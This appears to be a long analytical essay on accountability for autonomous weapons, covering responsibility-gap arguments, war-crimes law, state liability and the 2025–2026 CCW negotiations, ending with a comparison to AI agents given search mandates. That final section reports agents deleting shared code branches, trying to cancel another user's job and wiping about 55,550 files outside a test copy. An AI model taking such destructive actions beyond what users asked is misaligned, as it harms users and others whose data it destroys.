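Suppose a munition destroys a weather radar on a trailer in the wooded valley and kills the technician inside. The trailer was a civilian object, attacked because a person or a machine misidentified it as an air-defence radar. How far back an investigator must look for the cause depends on who or what selected the trailer.

### One strike, three arrangements

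If an operator chose the trailer from a video feed, the investigator can start with that operator and ask what the video showed, how long the operator looked at it, and what the briefing had said about civilian radars. A bad briefing may shift some of the blame, but the operator still looked at this trailer and decided to attack it.

If software suggested the trailer and an operator approved it, the investigator also has to find out why the software suggested it and whether the operator had any real chance of spotting the mistake.

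Under target-class autonomy, nobody looked at the trailer. Earlier decisions led to its destruction, and some of the people who made them may never have heard of the valley.

| Decision | Who might make it | How it could lead to the strike |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the target profile | Engineers | They describe the enemy radar so broadly that a weather radar also fits |
| Maintaining the signature library | Signals analysts | They keep an entry for a radar that the enemy has scrapped, and the weather radar matches it |
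| Testing | Test staff and legal reviewers | They never try the weapon against weather radars |
| Setting the confidence threshold | Commanders, on technical advice | They accept weak matches in order to miss fewer enemy radars |
| Drawing the area | Planners | They include a hill where the weather service parks its trailers |
| Launching | Commander and crew | They launch although the enemy radar has probably left |

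Most of these decisions also matter under the other arrangements, but there an operator may make up for a bad decision by rejecting the weather radar as a target.

The effects of these decisions also compound. In the search model, a weapon that searches 50 km² attacks the wrong object in 23% of missions. The figure rises to 39% if a poor library doubles the chance that the weapon attacks each lookalike it meets, or if planners double the search area. If both happen, it rises to 60%. That is an increase of 37 percentage points, while the two separate increases add up to only 32. The other 5 points arise only from the combination, so no calculation can assign them to the analysts or the planners alone. *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (Bo, 2025) describes the same difficulty with AI in targeting generally, where human and machine errors contribute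 to each other and often no single cause stands out.

### The argument that nobody is responsible

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, starts from how people assign responsibility for ordinary machines. If a candle burns a house down while its owner is using it properly, the owner is responsible. If the candle explodes, the maker is responsible, because candles are not supposed to explode. An operating manual likewise passes control, and with it responsibility, from the maker to the operator by describing what the machine will do.

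Matthias thinks this breaks down for machines that keep learning while in use:

1. It is just to hold people responsible for what a machine does only if they have enough control over it, which requires being able to predict its behaviour.
2. A machine that learns in use changes the rules it follows.
3. Neither its maker nor its operator can then predict its behaviour well enough to control it.
4. It is therefore unjust to hold either of them responsible for what it does.

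Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, applies a similar argument to war and adds a moral premise. Enemies deserve enough respect that somebody should answer for killing them, and their relatives are entitled to know who did it and why. The argument runs as follows:

1. A way of fighting is ethical only if it is usually possible to hold someone responsible for the deaths it causes.
2. Programmers cannot fairly answer for a weapon that makes its own choices, especially if they warned its buyers that it might attack the wrong targets.
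3. The commander cannot fairly answer for those choices either, because orders influence such a weapon but do not determine what it does.
4. The weapon cannot answer for them, because punishment requires something that can suffer.
5. Nobody else is left, so it is unethical to use such weapons.

Sparrow's example is a weapon that deliberately bombs surrendering soldiers for reasons of its own, with no targeting error. A Harpy has no such reasons and attacks when it finds a match, which may be wrong. Sparrow grants that using a merely unpredictable weapon is like firing long-range artillery, where the officer who gives the order accepts that some shells will miss. The paper lists LOCAAS, the American munition that was to find vehicles by laser, among existing autonomous weapons, and concludes that such weapons are still comparable to other long-range ones. So by Sparrow's own account, the argument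 does not apply to the strike on the weather radar.

Matthias's argument does not fit a Harpy well either, because the weapon does not rewrite its library in flight. It fits Scaleout's drones better, because automatic updates keep changing their recognition software, and a crew might launch a drone whose current software nobody has tested. But the people who decided to send out untested updates can answer for that decision.

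One remark by Matthias, in a footnote, does apply to the Harpy. He denies that statistics settle who is responsible. People can know that 97% of lifts run close to their best performance without knowing who should answer for a lift that fails. Similarly, a crew may know that its weapon attacks 2% of the lookalikes it meets without knowing which ones.

### Where critics put the responsibility

In *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems*, the ethicist Nathan Wood (2026) argues that people can control a weapon through the limits they set before launch. Wood borrows a distinction between a "policy loop", in which people write the rules, and a "firing loop", in which the weapon carries them out. On this view, people only need to be in the policy loop. Suppose an anti-tank weapon can tell tanks from cars but not from bulldozers. Its users can keep it away from building sites, or send it over farmland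 only at night, when farmers are unlikely to be out on their machines. If it hits a bulldozer anyway, they knowingly took that risk, like a soldier who throws a grenade into a building from which enemies are firing.

Wood's argument requires users to understand the weapon well enough to foresee roughly what it will do, and to act in good faith. It excludes weapons that learn in the field.

Wood rejects a stricter test, proposed by the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, under which people control a system only if it responds to the moral reasons that matter in the situation. A Harpy that finds a radar beside a clinic would fail that test. Wood replies that a thermostat would fail too, because it does not respond to the fact that a visitor will fall ill in a cold room. Yet its owner controls it and is at fault for forgetting the visitor.

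Wood's argument is convincing, but it sets a low standard for control. Wood says that someone who fires blindly into the air still controls the gun and is using it with gross negligence. Showing that a crew controlled its Harpy therefore establishes that the crew answers for the launch, but not how much blame it deserves.

Wood also thinks people can have less control when software recommends targets than when they use an autonomous weapon. A crew launching a Harpy has to think through the whole mission in advance, whereas an operator who defers to suggestions on a screen may stop making real decisions. That may be true of a careless operator, but in the valley example, a careful operator who approved each attack reduced wrong attacks from 39% of missions to 6%. The arrangement that makes responsibility clearest may not be the safest for the technician.

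According to Sparrow, armed forces prefer to hold the officer who ordered the weapon's use responsible. Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, go further and propose a "blank check", by which a person of high enough standing accepts responsibility in advance for whatever an autonomous weapon does. This would give the technician's family someone to confront, and it might make that person more careful. But accepting responsibility in advance cannot make someone guilty of an event they could not foresee. A minister who resigns over a subordinate's error takes responsibility in the same formal sense, and few people conclude that the minister made the error.

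A third reply spreads responsibility across an organisation. Schulzke's *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility* answers Sparrow by placing the problem within the military chain of command. Bo adds people outside that chain, including programmers and the workers who label training data. Spreading responsibility this way matches how armies build and use these weapons, but it also makes it easy for everyone to feel innocent. Bo cites an account of ordinary air strikes in which the analyst feels the commander demanded an unrealistic casualty estimate, while the commander believes the intelligence was good.

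Inquiries can also make the opposite mistake and blame whoever was nearest. Bo cites aviation research that found investigators kept blaming pilots even as automation took over more of the flying. The US Army board that recommended a reprimand for a Patriot officer in 2003 may have made a similar mistake.

### Three ways to hit the weather radar

In the first version of the strike, the crew knows that its weapon confuses this type of weather radar with the target and that the weather service has one on a hill in the valley, but launches without excluding the hill. The replies agree in this case, because the crew controlled the weapon, the commander accepted the risk and the organisation had passed on the warning. If they could have excluded the hill without any military disadvantage, they have almost no excuse.

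Suppose instead that a fault developed in the weather radar that morning and made its signal resemble the enemy's. No test or map could have warned anyone. Wood would say the crew controlled the weapon and had bad luck. The commander had accepted some general risk of error, and nobody in the organisation had done anything wrong. It seems right to blame no one. Matthias accepts the same result for an ordinary machine, holding that if a remotely steered Mars rover falls into a hole because of a sandstorm and the long radio delay, its operator is not responsible and society bears the loss.

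People can predict that a kind of error will happen even when they can't foresee the details of any one case. If each launch has a 1% chance of a wrong strike, an army that plans 500 launches should expect about five. Although each crew can honestly call its own wrong strike an accident, the person who approved all 500 launches cannot say that about the total, and has to explain why five wrong strikes were acceptable.

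In the third version, the crew's colleague, an analyst, failed to delete the library entry for a radar that the enemy scrapped two years ago. The weather service has since bought equipment with a similar signal. The crew loads the library, believing it is current, and launches.

Wood's account has trouble here if applied only to the crew, who acted properly on the information they had. The policy loop must also include the analyst, which makes the account much like the one that spreads responsibility across the organisation. The commander accepted a smaller risk than the weapon actually posed, and is at fault mainly for not asking how old the library was. Looking at the whole organisation gives the best answer. The analyst made the mistake, but more of the blame may belong to whoever allowed crews to load a library with no expiry date and, if the analyst had to check thousands of entries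 alone, to whoever assigned that work.

### Why an error rate rarely proves a crime

An operator who honestly mistakes the trailer for an air-defence radar on video normally commits no war crime, even if they checked carelessly, but they can still be morally to blame. Kevin Jon Heller, the legal scholar to whom Bo is replying, concludes that an accountability gap for autonomous weapons is worrying only if it is larger than the one that already exists for human soldiers. Bo objects that nobody can make this comparison properly, because figures for human targeting errors are lacking, and that the word "mistake" often hides failures of a whole system. Heller is right that the gap existed before autonomous weapons, but that does not justify leaving it open.

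The main obstacle to a war crimes conviction is the mental element, meaning what the accused must have intended or known. Crootof explains in *War Torts* (2016) that war crimes require a wilful act. Under Additional Protocol I, wilfulness includes recklessness, where a person knows a result is possible and accepts it, but not ordinary carelessness. The Rome Statute, the treaty that governs the International Criminal Court, generally requires both intent and knowledge. For a consequence, the accused must at least know that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events". According to Justice in Conflict's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (2025), the court declined in the Katanga case to extend this standard to people who foresee a risk and accept it.

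Suppose an officer sends a munition into the 100 km² valley knowing that it has a 39% chance of attacking the wrong object. Under the Rome Statute, the officer can truthfully say that an attack on the right object was the most likely outcome. A prosecutor would have a better case under the Protocol, because the officer knew the risk and went ahead anyway. If the risk were 1%, even that case would look weak, since soldiers accept risks of that size in many lawful attacks.

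Adding up the risk across launches does not solve the problem. With 500 launches at 1% each, the chance of at least one wrong strike is above 99%, so the planner is practically certain of one. But the planner of a large artillery campaign can be just as certain that some shells will go astray, and that alone does not show an intention to hit civilians. Bo also points out that states have not agreed on an error rate above which a weapon counts as indiscriminate.

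Lowering the standard to recklessness would help less than one might expect. Bo (2021) argues in *Autonomous Weapons and the Responsibility Gap in light of the Mens Rea* that people who rely on automated targeting would usually not count as reckless, because working with such systems changes how they perceive and understand the risk. For example, a crew that never thinks about weather radars has not accepted the risk of hitting one.

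The law has other gaps. Bo (2022) notes in *Three Individual Criminal Responsibility Gaps with Autonomous Weapon Systems* that failing to verify a target breaches the law of war but is not in itself a war crime. Neither treaty has a separate crime for attacks that simply fail to distinguish between military and civilian objects. International courts have treated such attacks as attacks directed against civilians, which poorly describes the actions of a crew that was looking for air-defence radars. The Protocol's version of the crime also requires death or serious injury, so it would not apply if the technician had been away.

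It is also difficult to hold an operator responsible for watching a supervised weapon and failing to cancel its attack, because the crime would consist of doing nothing. Bo reports that most national legal systems can punish this if the person had a duty to act. The drafters of the Rome Statute deleted a provision on the subject, and scholars still disagree about what the deletion implies. In any case, the operator must have been able to act, so a crew with no link to its Harpy could not be liable on this basis.

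Responsibility is much easier to assign in some cases, such as Crootof's examples of a person who deliberately programs a weapon to commit a war crime and one who recklessly sends into a city a weapon that cannot distinguish lawful targets from unlawful ones. All of this is still largely prediction. When Bo wrote in 2025, nobody had yet prosecuted a war crime committed with an autonomous weapon or another AI targeting system.

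### The commander and the weapon

Command responsibility is too narrow to fill the gap. It applies when a superior has effective control over subordinates who commit crimes, knows or has reason to know of the crimes, and fails to prevent or punish them.

Crootof explains why command responsibility is hard to apply when the subordinate is a weapon. A weapon has no intentions, so it cannot commit a crime for the commander to prevent. Nobody can punish it, and a commander may have no means of stopping it after launch. The knowledge requirement is also a problem, because a superior has reason to know of a crime only after receiving information alarming enough to justify further inquiry.

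The doctrine of command responsibility still applies to the people who work with the weapon. If a crew recklessly launches Harpys beside an airport and its commander finds out and does nothing, the commander may be guilty. But the library analyst's carelessness is not a war crime, so the analyst's superior cannot be guilty of failing to prevent one.

Commanders also remain responsible for their own orders. If a weapon strikes a weather radar by mistake, investigators may find that it confuses that type of radar with its target. A commander who reads the findings and orders the same mission again accepts a known risk, so another mistaken strike could be reckless even if the first was an accident.

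### What the state owes

A state must make reparation for its violations of international law, and the victim does not have to identify a guilty individual. Crootof argues that a state should answer for what its autonomous weapons do, whether one compares them to equipment or to soldiers. If the state is responsible, the technician's family does not have to divide blame among analysts, planners and crew.

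But the duty applies only if there was a violation. An army that takes every feasible precaution and still hits a weather radar may owe nothing. In a later article also called *War Torts*, Crootof (2022) calls this an accountability gap built into the law of armed conflict, because nobody is liable for harm that is lawful and unintended, however terrible.

In both articles, Crootof proposes borrowing from tort law, the part of domestic law that makes people pay for injuries they cause without treating them as criminals. The 2016 version would make states strictly liable for serious violations by their autonomous weapons, so they would have to pay even if nobody had been careless. The 2022 version would make states pay for civilian harm from lawful and unlawful acts alike. The broader version seems better for the valley, because if strict liability covered only autonomous weapons, a state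 could try to avoid paying by claiming that an operator had picked the trailer, and the family might have no way to disprove it.

Paying for wrong attacks could also affect how armies set their weapons. In the earlier threshold example, a stricter setting reduced right attacks by about five percentage points and wrong ones by about twelve. A state that paid for every wrong attack would gain from the stricter setting if each wrong attack cost it more than about 44% of the value of a right one. At present, victims bear much of the loss from a wrong attack, so the army has less reason to choose the stricter setting.

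States sometimes pay without admitting fault. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of the 290 people killed when the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. It also paid about $32 million for civilian deaths and injuries in Afghanistan and Iraq between 2001 and early 2007. Crootof infers that governments may object less to paying than to accepting moral blame. The evidence supports this only for voluntary payments, where the government decides whom to pay and how much. Agreeing in advance to pay for every wrong strike is a much larger commitment. *Implementing War Torts* (Crootof 2023) discusses the rules such a system would need, including standards of causation and possible defences.

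Even strict liability would not help a family that cannot show whose weapon hit the trailer.

### What complete records would show

One way to tell a real gap in responsibility from a failure to investigate is to ask whether complete records would identify someone at fault. In the case of the outdated library, they would. If the army cannot say which library the crew loaded or who last checked it, the army has failed to keep track of its own work, and someone is still responsible even though a machine chose the trailer.

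This kind of failure is easier to avoid than the loss of data aboard a munition that explodes, because people write the profile, update the library, set the threshold and draw the area on the ground, where the army can keep copies of everything. An investigator could get the weather radar's normal signal from its maker and compare it with the library the crew used. A match with the scrapped enemy radar would suggest an error by the analyst's office. If the signal matched only because the threshold was loose, the investigator could ask who set it. If it did not match at all, the radar or the munition may have malfunctioned. In this respect, a strike under target-class autonomy could be easier to investigate than one by an operator, because nobody can rerun the operator's judgement.

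Other gaps would remain even with perfect records. The Rome Statute would probably still not cover an officer who knowingly accepted a 39% risk, and the family would still have no right to payment if the army had been careful. A series of small lapses by different people might cause a death even if no single lapse was serious enough to punish. None of these gaps is unique to machines, but when weapons choose their own targets, wrong strikes are likely to result less often from a clear decision to attack a particular object and more often from accepted risks and small early lapses.

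The law also gives armies a reason not to investigate their wrong strikes. Recklessness depends on what a person knew, so a force that never examines these strikes can keep its commanders ignorant and therefore not guilty of recklessness. The Red Cross commentary on the Protocol, which Crootof quotes, partly addresses this by treating failure to seek precise information as negligence that deserves at least disciplinary punishment. An army could therefore discipline a commander for not asking what the last Harpy hit.

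## Which limits would help, and which have states accepted?

When a munition searches alone, nobody looks at the object before the strike, so any protection for a weather radar or a civilian lorry must be in place before launch. The main proposed limits appear in the December 2025 rolling text, the running draft from which the UN expert group on lethal autonomous weapons (the CCW GGE on LAWS) built its report. Under the draft, states would limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks a weapon may make by itself. The draft also covers deactivation and weapons that change their own mission. These limits address different errors, and some would burden an army much more than others.

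### Which objects may the weapon look for?

Limiting a weapon to a narrow class of targets leaves fewer other objects it could mistake for them, and a simple target profile is easier for people to understand. According to *Increasing Complexity* (2023), a study by the Dutch peace organisation PAX, older autonomous weapons that shoot down incoming projectiles have fixed and fairly simple profiles, so an operator is more likely to know what might trigger an attack.

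The ICRC would further limit the targets of autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature. Under the law of war, an object can be a military objective because of its nature, location, purpose or use. Warships, tanks and military radars qualify by nature because armed forces have them for fighting, and they remain military wherever they are. A bridge may qualify by location if the enemy has to cross it, and a hotel may qualify by purpose if enemy officers plan to move in. A bus qualifies by use only while it is carrying troops.

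The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) describes a bus that carries soldiers for a while and returns to purely civilian service before the weapon strikes it. Better recognition software would not prevent this, because the weapon has correctly recognised a bus. The same problem would arise in the wooded valley if soldiers were using five of its fifty lorries. A munition that attacked any lorry would hit a civilian one nine times out of ten, even if it never mistook anything else for a lorry.

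Restricting the class to objects that are military by nature would largely remove this error, but it would leave several others. A missile sent after a warship can still hit a freighter. The restriction would not exclude an allied air-defence radar or a tank whose crew has surrendered, because both are military by nature. It also would not protect patients in a clinic next to a genuine radar.

How much the restriction would hamper an attacking force depends on the enemy. A regular army has plenty of tanks and radars to attack, but an armed group that travels in pick-up trucks has almost nothing that is military by nature, so the restriction would come close to banning searching weapons against it. The restriction could also encourage regular armies to move troops by bus. The attacking force would lose less than this suggests, because an operator could still pick out and attack a bus full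 of soldiers.

### Should these weapons ever target people?

The ICRC would also prohibit autonomous weapons that target people. Its proposal covers weapons "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", a phrase close to the treaty definition of an anti-personnel mine. It also covers any weapon whose target profile represents people in some other way.

The ICRC finds it difficult to envisage realistic combat in which such a weapon would not create a significant risk of violating the law. The concern is for civilians and for soldiers who are wounded, sick or surrendering. The law protects these soldiers and forbids conducting an attack on the basis that there will be no survivors. The difficulty is that a soldier who surrenders is protected from that moment but has much the same outline and body heat as before.

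The ICRC also expects the weapons to spread beyond war. Police might use them, although human rights law allows force only when absolutely necessary and as a last resort. Armed groups and criminals might acquire or modify them. Edwards (2026), in *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots*, reports that the UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, wants a prohibition too, covering weapons that target people in practice as well as those designed to do so.

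One objection is that it would be strange for the ban to let a munition attack a troop carrier with ten soldiers inside but not a single soldier standing beside it. Supporters can answer that the distinction reflects what a weapon can reliably recognise, since a troop carrier is easier to classify than a person. That answer is reasonable but incomplete, because the soldiers inside may also be trying to surrender.

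The ICRC's argument about combat also supports a slightly narrower rule than the ban it proposes. The ICRC finds exceptions difficult to envisage, but its ban would apply "in all circumstances". An army might seek an exception for a fenced and mined border strip that no civilian can enter. The risk to civilians there could be very low, but a deserter crossing with raised hands would still look like a target. The exception would need a way to recognise surrender, and the ICRC could fairly say that nobody has demonstrated one.

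The law already forbids attacks on civilians and on soldiers who surrender, which is a further objection to a ban. But it is hard to convict anyone of such an attack when the crew launched the weapon hours earlier without a specific target. A ban would apply when engineers design the weapon, and investigators can examine the design.

The argument that a ban would keep these weapons from criminals is weaker, because a treaty does not bind criminals and a camera-guided munition that recognises trucks may need only new software to recognise people. A ban would probably still reduce the number of factories making such weapons. Armies would lose most from a ban in infantry fighting, where the targets are mainly people and jamming often cuts the link to an operator.

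### Where, for how long and how many times?

A smaller search area contains fewer lookalikes, but it helps much more if the crew knows roughly where the radar is. In the 100 km² valley of the search model, the weapon makes a right attack in 57% of missions and a wrong one in 39%. If good intelligence places the radar in the northern half and the crew searches only there, those figures improve to 71% and 23%. If the crew chooses the northern half just to satisfy a rule, the radar will be there only half the time, and the figures fall to 35% and 31%.

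An area limit can also keep a weapon away from a town or an airport. It does not protect a lorry inside the boundary, and it may fail to contain a stray weapon, like the missile that came down in Sofia.

A time limit reduces errors caused by changes after launch. For example, a munition might have already searched a whole valley and be circling until a radar truck comes out of a barn. If five new lorries enter the valley every hour and the munition attacks 2% of them, the chance of a wrong attack is 18% after two hours and 59% after nine, assuming the radar truck never appears.

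A time limit would make loitering munitions much less useful to armies, which buy them for their ability to wait. An enemy who knew the limit was two hours could keep a truck in a barn until the time ran out. The army could then send a second munition, which would endanger as many lorries per hour as the first. But the crew would have to decide again whether to launch, and could first check whether the front had moved or the truck had left.

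A limit on the number of attacks changes little for a single-use munition, but it matters for reusable drones. The table shows the same model applied to a drone that flies over the whole valley with several missiles and cannot tell whether it has hit the right vehicle.

| Attacks allowed | Chance of hitting the radar | Average number of wrong attacks |
|---|---|---|
| One | 57% | 0.39 |
| Two | 81% | 0.75 |
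| No limit | 90% | 1.00 |

Allowing a second attack adds 24 percentage points to the chance of success and about 0.36 wrong attacks per mission. Removing the limit adds another 0.25 wrong attacks but only nine more points. An army might therefore accept a limit of two attacks without giving up much chance of success.

A limit on the number of attacks would have to specify whose attacks count. If each munition is limited to one attack, ten launched together can still make ten. Counting attacks is even harder in the changing networks that EJIL:Talk! describes.

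### Surroundings, deactivation and changes of mission

Keeping searches away from civilians protects people near a real target, which accurate recognition alone cannot do. It also tends to reduce the number of things the weapon could mistake for a target. It does not protect people who arrive after launch unless someone notices them. PAX writes that users of older defensive weapons are next to the weapon, so they can see when the surroundings change and adapt it or switch it off. The crew of a loitering munition may be hundreds of kilometres away.

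This limit would seriously handicap an army fighting over towns. The army would have to give up target-class autonomy there, and its enemy could respond by moving radars into the streets. The December draft has no separate rule on surroundings. It mentions harm to civilians only as the reason for keeping a weapon within a defined perimeter and restricting what it may attack.

The draft's "and/or" wording lets states ensure that people can deactivate the weapon in time, build in a mechanism that makes it destroy or disable itself, or do both. A crew with a working link can call off the search if it learns that its own side has captured the radar. A timer cannot take such new information into account, but it works without a link and limits how long the weapon stays dangerous, including after it lands without exploding.

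A state could apparently comply by fitting only a timer, which would be easier than providing a reliable link to the crew. A timer adds little to the cost of a munition that will soon run out of fuel. A reliable link costs more, may reveal the crew's position, and is the first thing an enemy will try to jam.

The draft would also stop a weapon from significantly changing its mission parameters without human intervention, including by learning during the mission. This would help keep the weapon in flight the same as the one people tested, but it would also preserve their mistakes, such as an outdated entry in a signature library. It would probably still allow the "go for broke" tactic, in which the confidence threshold drops towards the end of a flight, because planners can set that schedule before launch.

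Automatic updates between flights, like Scaleout's, are a harder case. They require no human intervention, but they don't change a drone's mission in the middle of an attack. The draft does not define "significantly", so governments could disagree about whether a retrained model meets that threshold. If people had to approve each update, drones would adapt more slowly to new camouflage. That seems a small drawback for a chance to catch a wrong label before it spreads.

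Outsiders would find most of these limits difficult to check, because the search area, the confidence threshold and the classes of target a camera may look for are software settings, which a crew can change after an inspector has left. Limits set by hardware are easier to check. Fuel limits flight time, a munition with one warhead can attack only once, and a receiver that detects only radar signals cannot search for people.

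### From the December draft to the September report

Even in December, states had not firmly accepted these limits. The group had reached only provisional consensus, on the understanding that no part was final until the whole was agreed. The draft also provided that states "should" take the measures, which is weaker than "must".

Another rolling text followed in June 2026 and a draft report on 7 July, according to the document list kept by UNODA, the UN's disarmament office. In August the ICRC objected that the July draft no longer restricted autonomous weapons to objectives that are military by nature and did not ban targeting people. It proposed a paragraph on each point. It still called the draft a strong and sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty, and urged states to keep the existing measures on human judgement and control.

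The earlier text may not have contained quite what the ICRC wanted back. One passage it cites, a paragraph of the December draft, would "restrict their use to military objects" and does not mention nature. A "military object" could mean something like a tank, as the ICRC seems to assume, or anything that is a lawful target at the time, which would include the bus. On either reading, "objects" probably excludes people, so the deletion may have removed some protection for them too.

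The chair circulated a revised draft on 3 September, and the group adopted its report the next day. The following week, delegations discussed the report at a meeting to prepare for the convention's review conference. A machine-made transcript, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, records Austria's complaint that a few delegations had proposed fundamental changes at the last minute. Austria said that "important paragraphs" had gone and that the outcome was well below its expectations. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) also criticises the text but judges it sufficient to start negotiations.

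At the same meeting, the chair, Robert in den Bosch, summarised what the group had agreed. The elements include a requirement of control and human judgement, with some detail on how people exercise it, as well as measures on responsibility and on reducing risk throughout a weapon's life. He did not mention a restriction to objectives that are military by nature or a ban on targeting people. In November, Stop Killer Robots was still protesting about the delay to such a ban.

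Shortly before the adoption, Türkiye said it took the paragraphs worded with "must" to reflect obligations that states already have, according to the United Nations transcript. It named six of these paragraphs as examples. They did not include paragraph 36, which contained the measures on human judgement and control in the July draft.

Türkiye did mention paragraph 36(d), however, saying that it does not rule out autonomous functions, including navigation and self-protection, within mission parameters that a person has authorised. The limit on a munition changing its own mission therefore seems to have survived in some form. On Türkiye's reading, a munition could change course to avoid being shot down, but presumably could not add a new class of target.

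The wording also changed slightly, from "human judgement and control" in the December draft to "control and human judgment", which both Türkiye and the chair used in September. In the new order, "human" no longer clearly describes "control". A government that wanted software to do some of the controlling could exploit that ambiguity.

### The argument over a treaty

The report recommended that the review conference endorse these elements without prejudging later discussions. It also recommended that the conference decide by consensus how work should continue, which meant that any state could block the next step.

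By Stop Killer Robots' count, which Edwards cites, 130 countries want a binding treaty and about a dozen oppose one. During the conference, the campaign counted 98 states that supported negotiating a treaty or were open to it. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) counts more than 70 that made a more specific commitment, accepting the group's elements as the basis for negotiations. Brazil had already declared this position on behalf of 42 countries in September 2025.

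According to Jurist, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a binding protocol. Most governments at the conference held that the existing laws of war were not written with automated targeting in mind. Austria had argued in September that technology was moving too fast for more open-ended talks, and warned that without common rules each state would interpret the law in its own way.

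The United States preferred voluntary norms and, like Russia, holds that existing law is enough. At the September meeting, Russia said it saw no convincing arguments for further restrictions. It believes these weapons have large advantages and could reduce the harm done in war. It agrees that people must control them, but wants each state to choose how.

Russia is right that a searching weapon may sometimes do less harm than the alternative. One munition that finds a radar could replace an artillery barrage on the whole orchard. But this is a better reason for well-chosen limits than for no limits. A crew also can't work out what to do from the claim that "existing law is enough", because even the ICRC and Sari disagree about what existing law requires at launch. Austria's worry seems justified if each government picks its own reading.

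Türkiye opposes using the group's work as a step towards a treaty. It has not joined Additional Protocol I and does not want to take on new obligations through the report instead. It also rejects any reading of the report that would require constant direct human control over every phase of a weapon's use. Türkiye has an industry to protect, including the maker of the Kargu-2, and insisted that the report should not restrict legitimate research or require anyone to share source code or training data. That may be a reasonable commercial position, but without the code or data other states could hardly check what a weapon's software will attack.

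Other military powers were less explicit. At the September meeting, Britain wanted a new mandate that preserved the consensus, and China wanted one acceptable to everyone. Neither said that the result should be binding.

### What the November conference decided

The conference opened on 16 November 2026. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives a detailed account of the bargaining, though it is openly critical of both countries and relies partly on hallway talk. Early in the week, a clear majority backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. By Thursday evening, delegations had put the proposal's main parts in square brackets, which usually mark disputed text.

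The treaty's supporters then made repeated concessions. At about two o'clock on Saturday morning, the text on the screen still provided for states to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions was gone.

The expert group has 2027 and 2028 to draft an instrument, and states will decide only at the end whether it becomes a binding protocol or a voluntary framework. Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided, defended the result as a "significant step forward", while the ICRC regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate a treaty. Thöni has a point, because the new mandate, unlike the previous one, commits the group to producing an instrument. However, the instrument does not have to include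 any limit on class, area or duration.

Governments can still impose such limits on their own forces. An army could adopt every measure in the December draft before the UN group finishes its work, and the expected update of Directive 3000.09 may change the American rules by then. However, a government could also relax its own rules in the middle of a war, when jamming and a shortage of operators would give it the strongest reasons to do so.

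## Do AI agents told to search for a kind of thing fail in similar ways?

People also give orders like the Harpy crew's to AI agents, which are AI systems that use software tools to pursue an assigned goal. A bank can tell an agent to find and close fraudulent accounts, an engineer can tell one to delete unused files, and a software company can tell one to find security flaws in its code. Each of these orders is a search mandate, an instruction to find and act on things of a given kind without a list of them. If the bank instead supplied twelve account numbers, it would be choosing a specific group of accounts, and the agent would only have to close them.

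| Searching weapon | Agent told to close fraudulent accounts |
|---|---|
| Target class, such as air-defence radars | The instruction |
| Target profile | The agent's reading of "fraudulent" |
| Confidence threshold | How much evidence the agent requires before it closes an account |
| Search area | The accounts that its permissions let it reach |
| Operator | The user who gives the instruction and may approve closures |

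The companies that have published accounts of agent failures do not compare them with weapons, so the parallel is an inference from how the two kinds of search work.

The comparison is loosest for the profile and the area. A Harpy carries a fixed signature library, but an agent told to find "unused" files often has no written definition of "unused". It works out a test from the instruction and from what it finds, and may use a different test the next day. The agent may also have access to everything the user's login can reach, which is often far more than the user had in mind.

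### Ten thousand accounts

Suppose 5 of a bank's 10,000 accounts are fraudulent. The bank's agent catches 90% of the fraudulent accounts and wrongly flags 0.1% of the honest ones, which is one-twentieth of the false-alarm rate of the hypothetical munition in the valley.

Fraudulent accounts closed: 5 × 0.9 = 4.5

Honest accounts closed: 9,995 × 0.001 ≈ 10

About 69% of the closures are therefore wrong, because honest accounts, like the lorries in the valley, are so common.

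A munition can make at most one mistake because it is destroyed when it attacks, but the bank's agent can keep making them. If a munition's threshold is too loose, it becomes less likely to hit the radar because it may attack something else first. An agent that accepts weaker evidence never catches less fraud, so the bank has one less practical reason to be cautious, and honest customers suffer much of the harm from the agent's mistakes.

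Wider permissions lead to more mistakes, as a larger search area does. If the agent can also reach a million accounts at a sister company that has no fraud, it will close about 1,000 more honest accounts without catching anyone. Repeating the search may also add mistakes. An agent that runs every night will close about 300 honest accounts in a month if it makes new errors each time, but only about ten if the same odd features mislead it every night.

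But the bank can easily have a clerk check each flagged account before closing it, a remedy that an army often lacks. The agent flags only fourteen or fifteen accounts, so a clerk who spent a quarter of an hour on each would finish in under four hours. Checking all 10,000 that way would take 2,500 hours. Few frauds are so urgent that the closures can't wait for the clerk's check.

### Deleting the wrong things

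*How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gives two examples of how an agent can misapply a short, ordinary request. Both are adapted from the company's internal log of its agents' misbehaviour. In the first, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", which are parallel versions of a program's code. The agent listed the branches on a shared server, picked out those that fitted a pattern and issued a command to delete them, although the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. In the second, a user said "cancel my job". The agent searched a computer cluster, chose the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it, though it might have belonged to someone else.

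The request about branches left the class unclear. In the request about the job, the class was clear, but the agent chose what may have been a lookalike. In Sari's terms, the second failure was one of individuation. This may be the more common kind, since *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) describes wrong details in a command, such as the wrong recipient for an email or the wrong account for a transfer, as the most common way agents misuse tools.

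A larger accident in September 2026 concerned the search area. According to InternetUA, a developer had asked Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to work on a test copy of some files and leave the originals alone. The copy contained 614 folders that were pointers to the originals. When the agent cleared out the copy, it followed the pointers and deleted about 55,550 files in under two minutes. Only about 7,300 of them should have been deleted, so about 87% of the deletions were wrong. The developer had previously run ten similar tasks without trouble.

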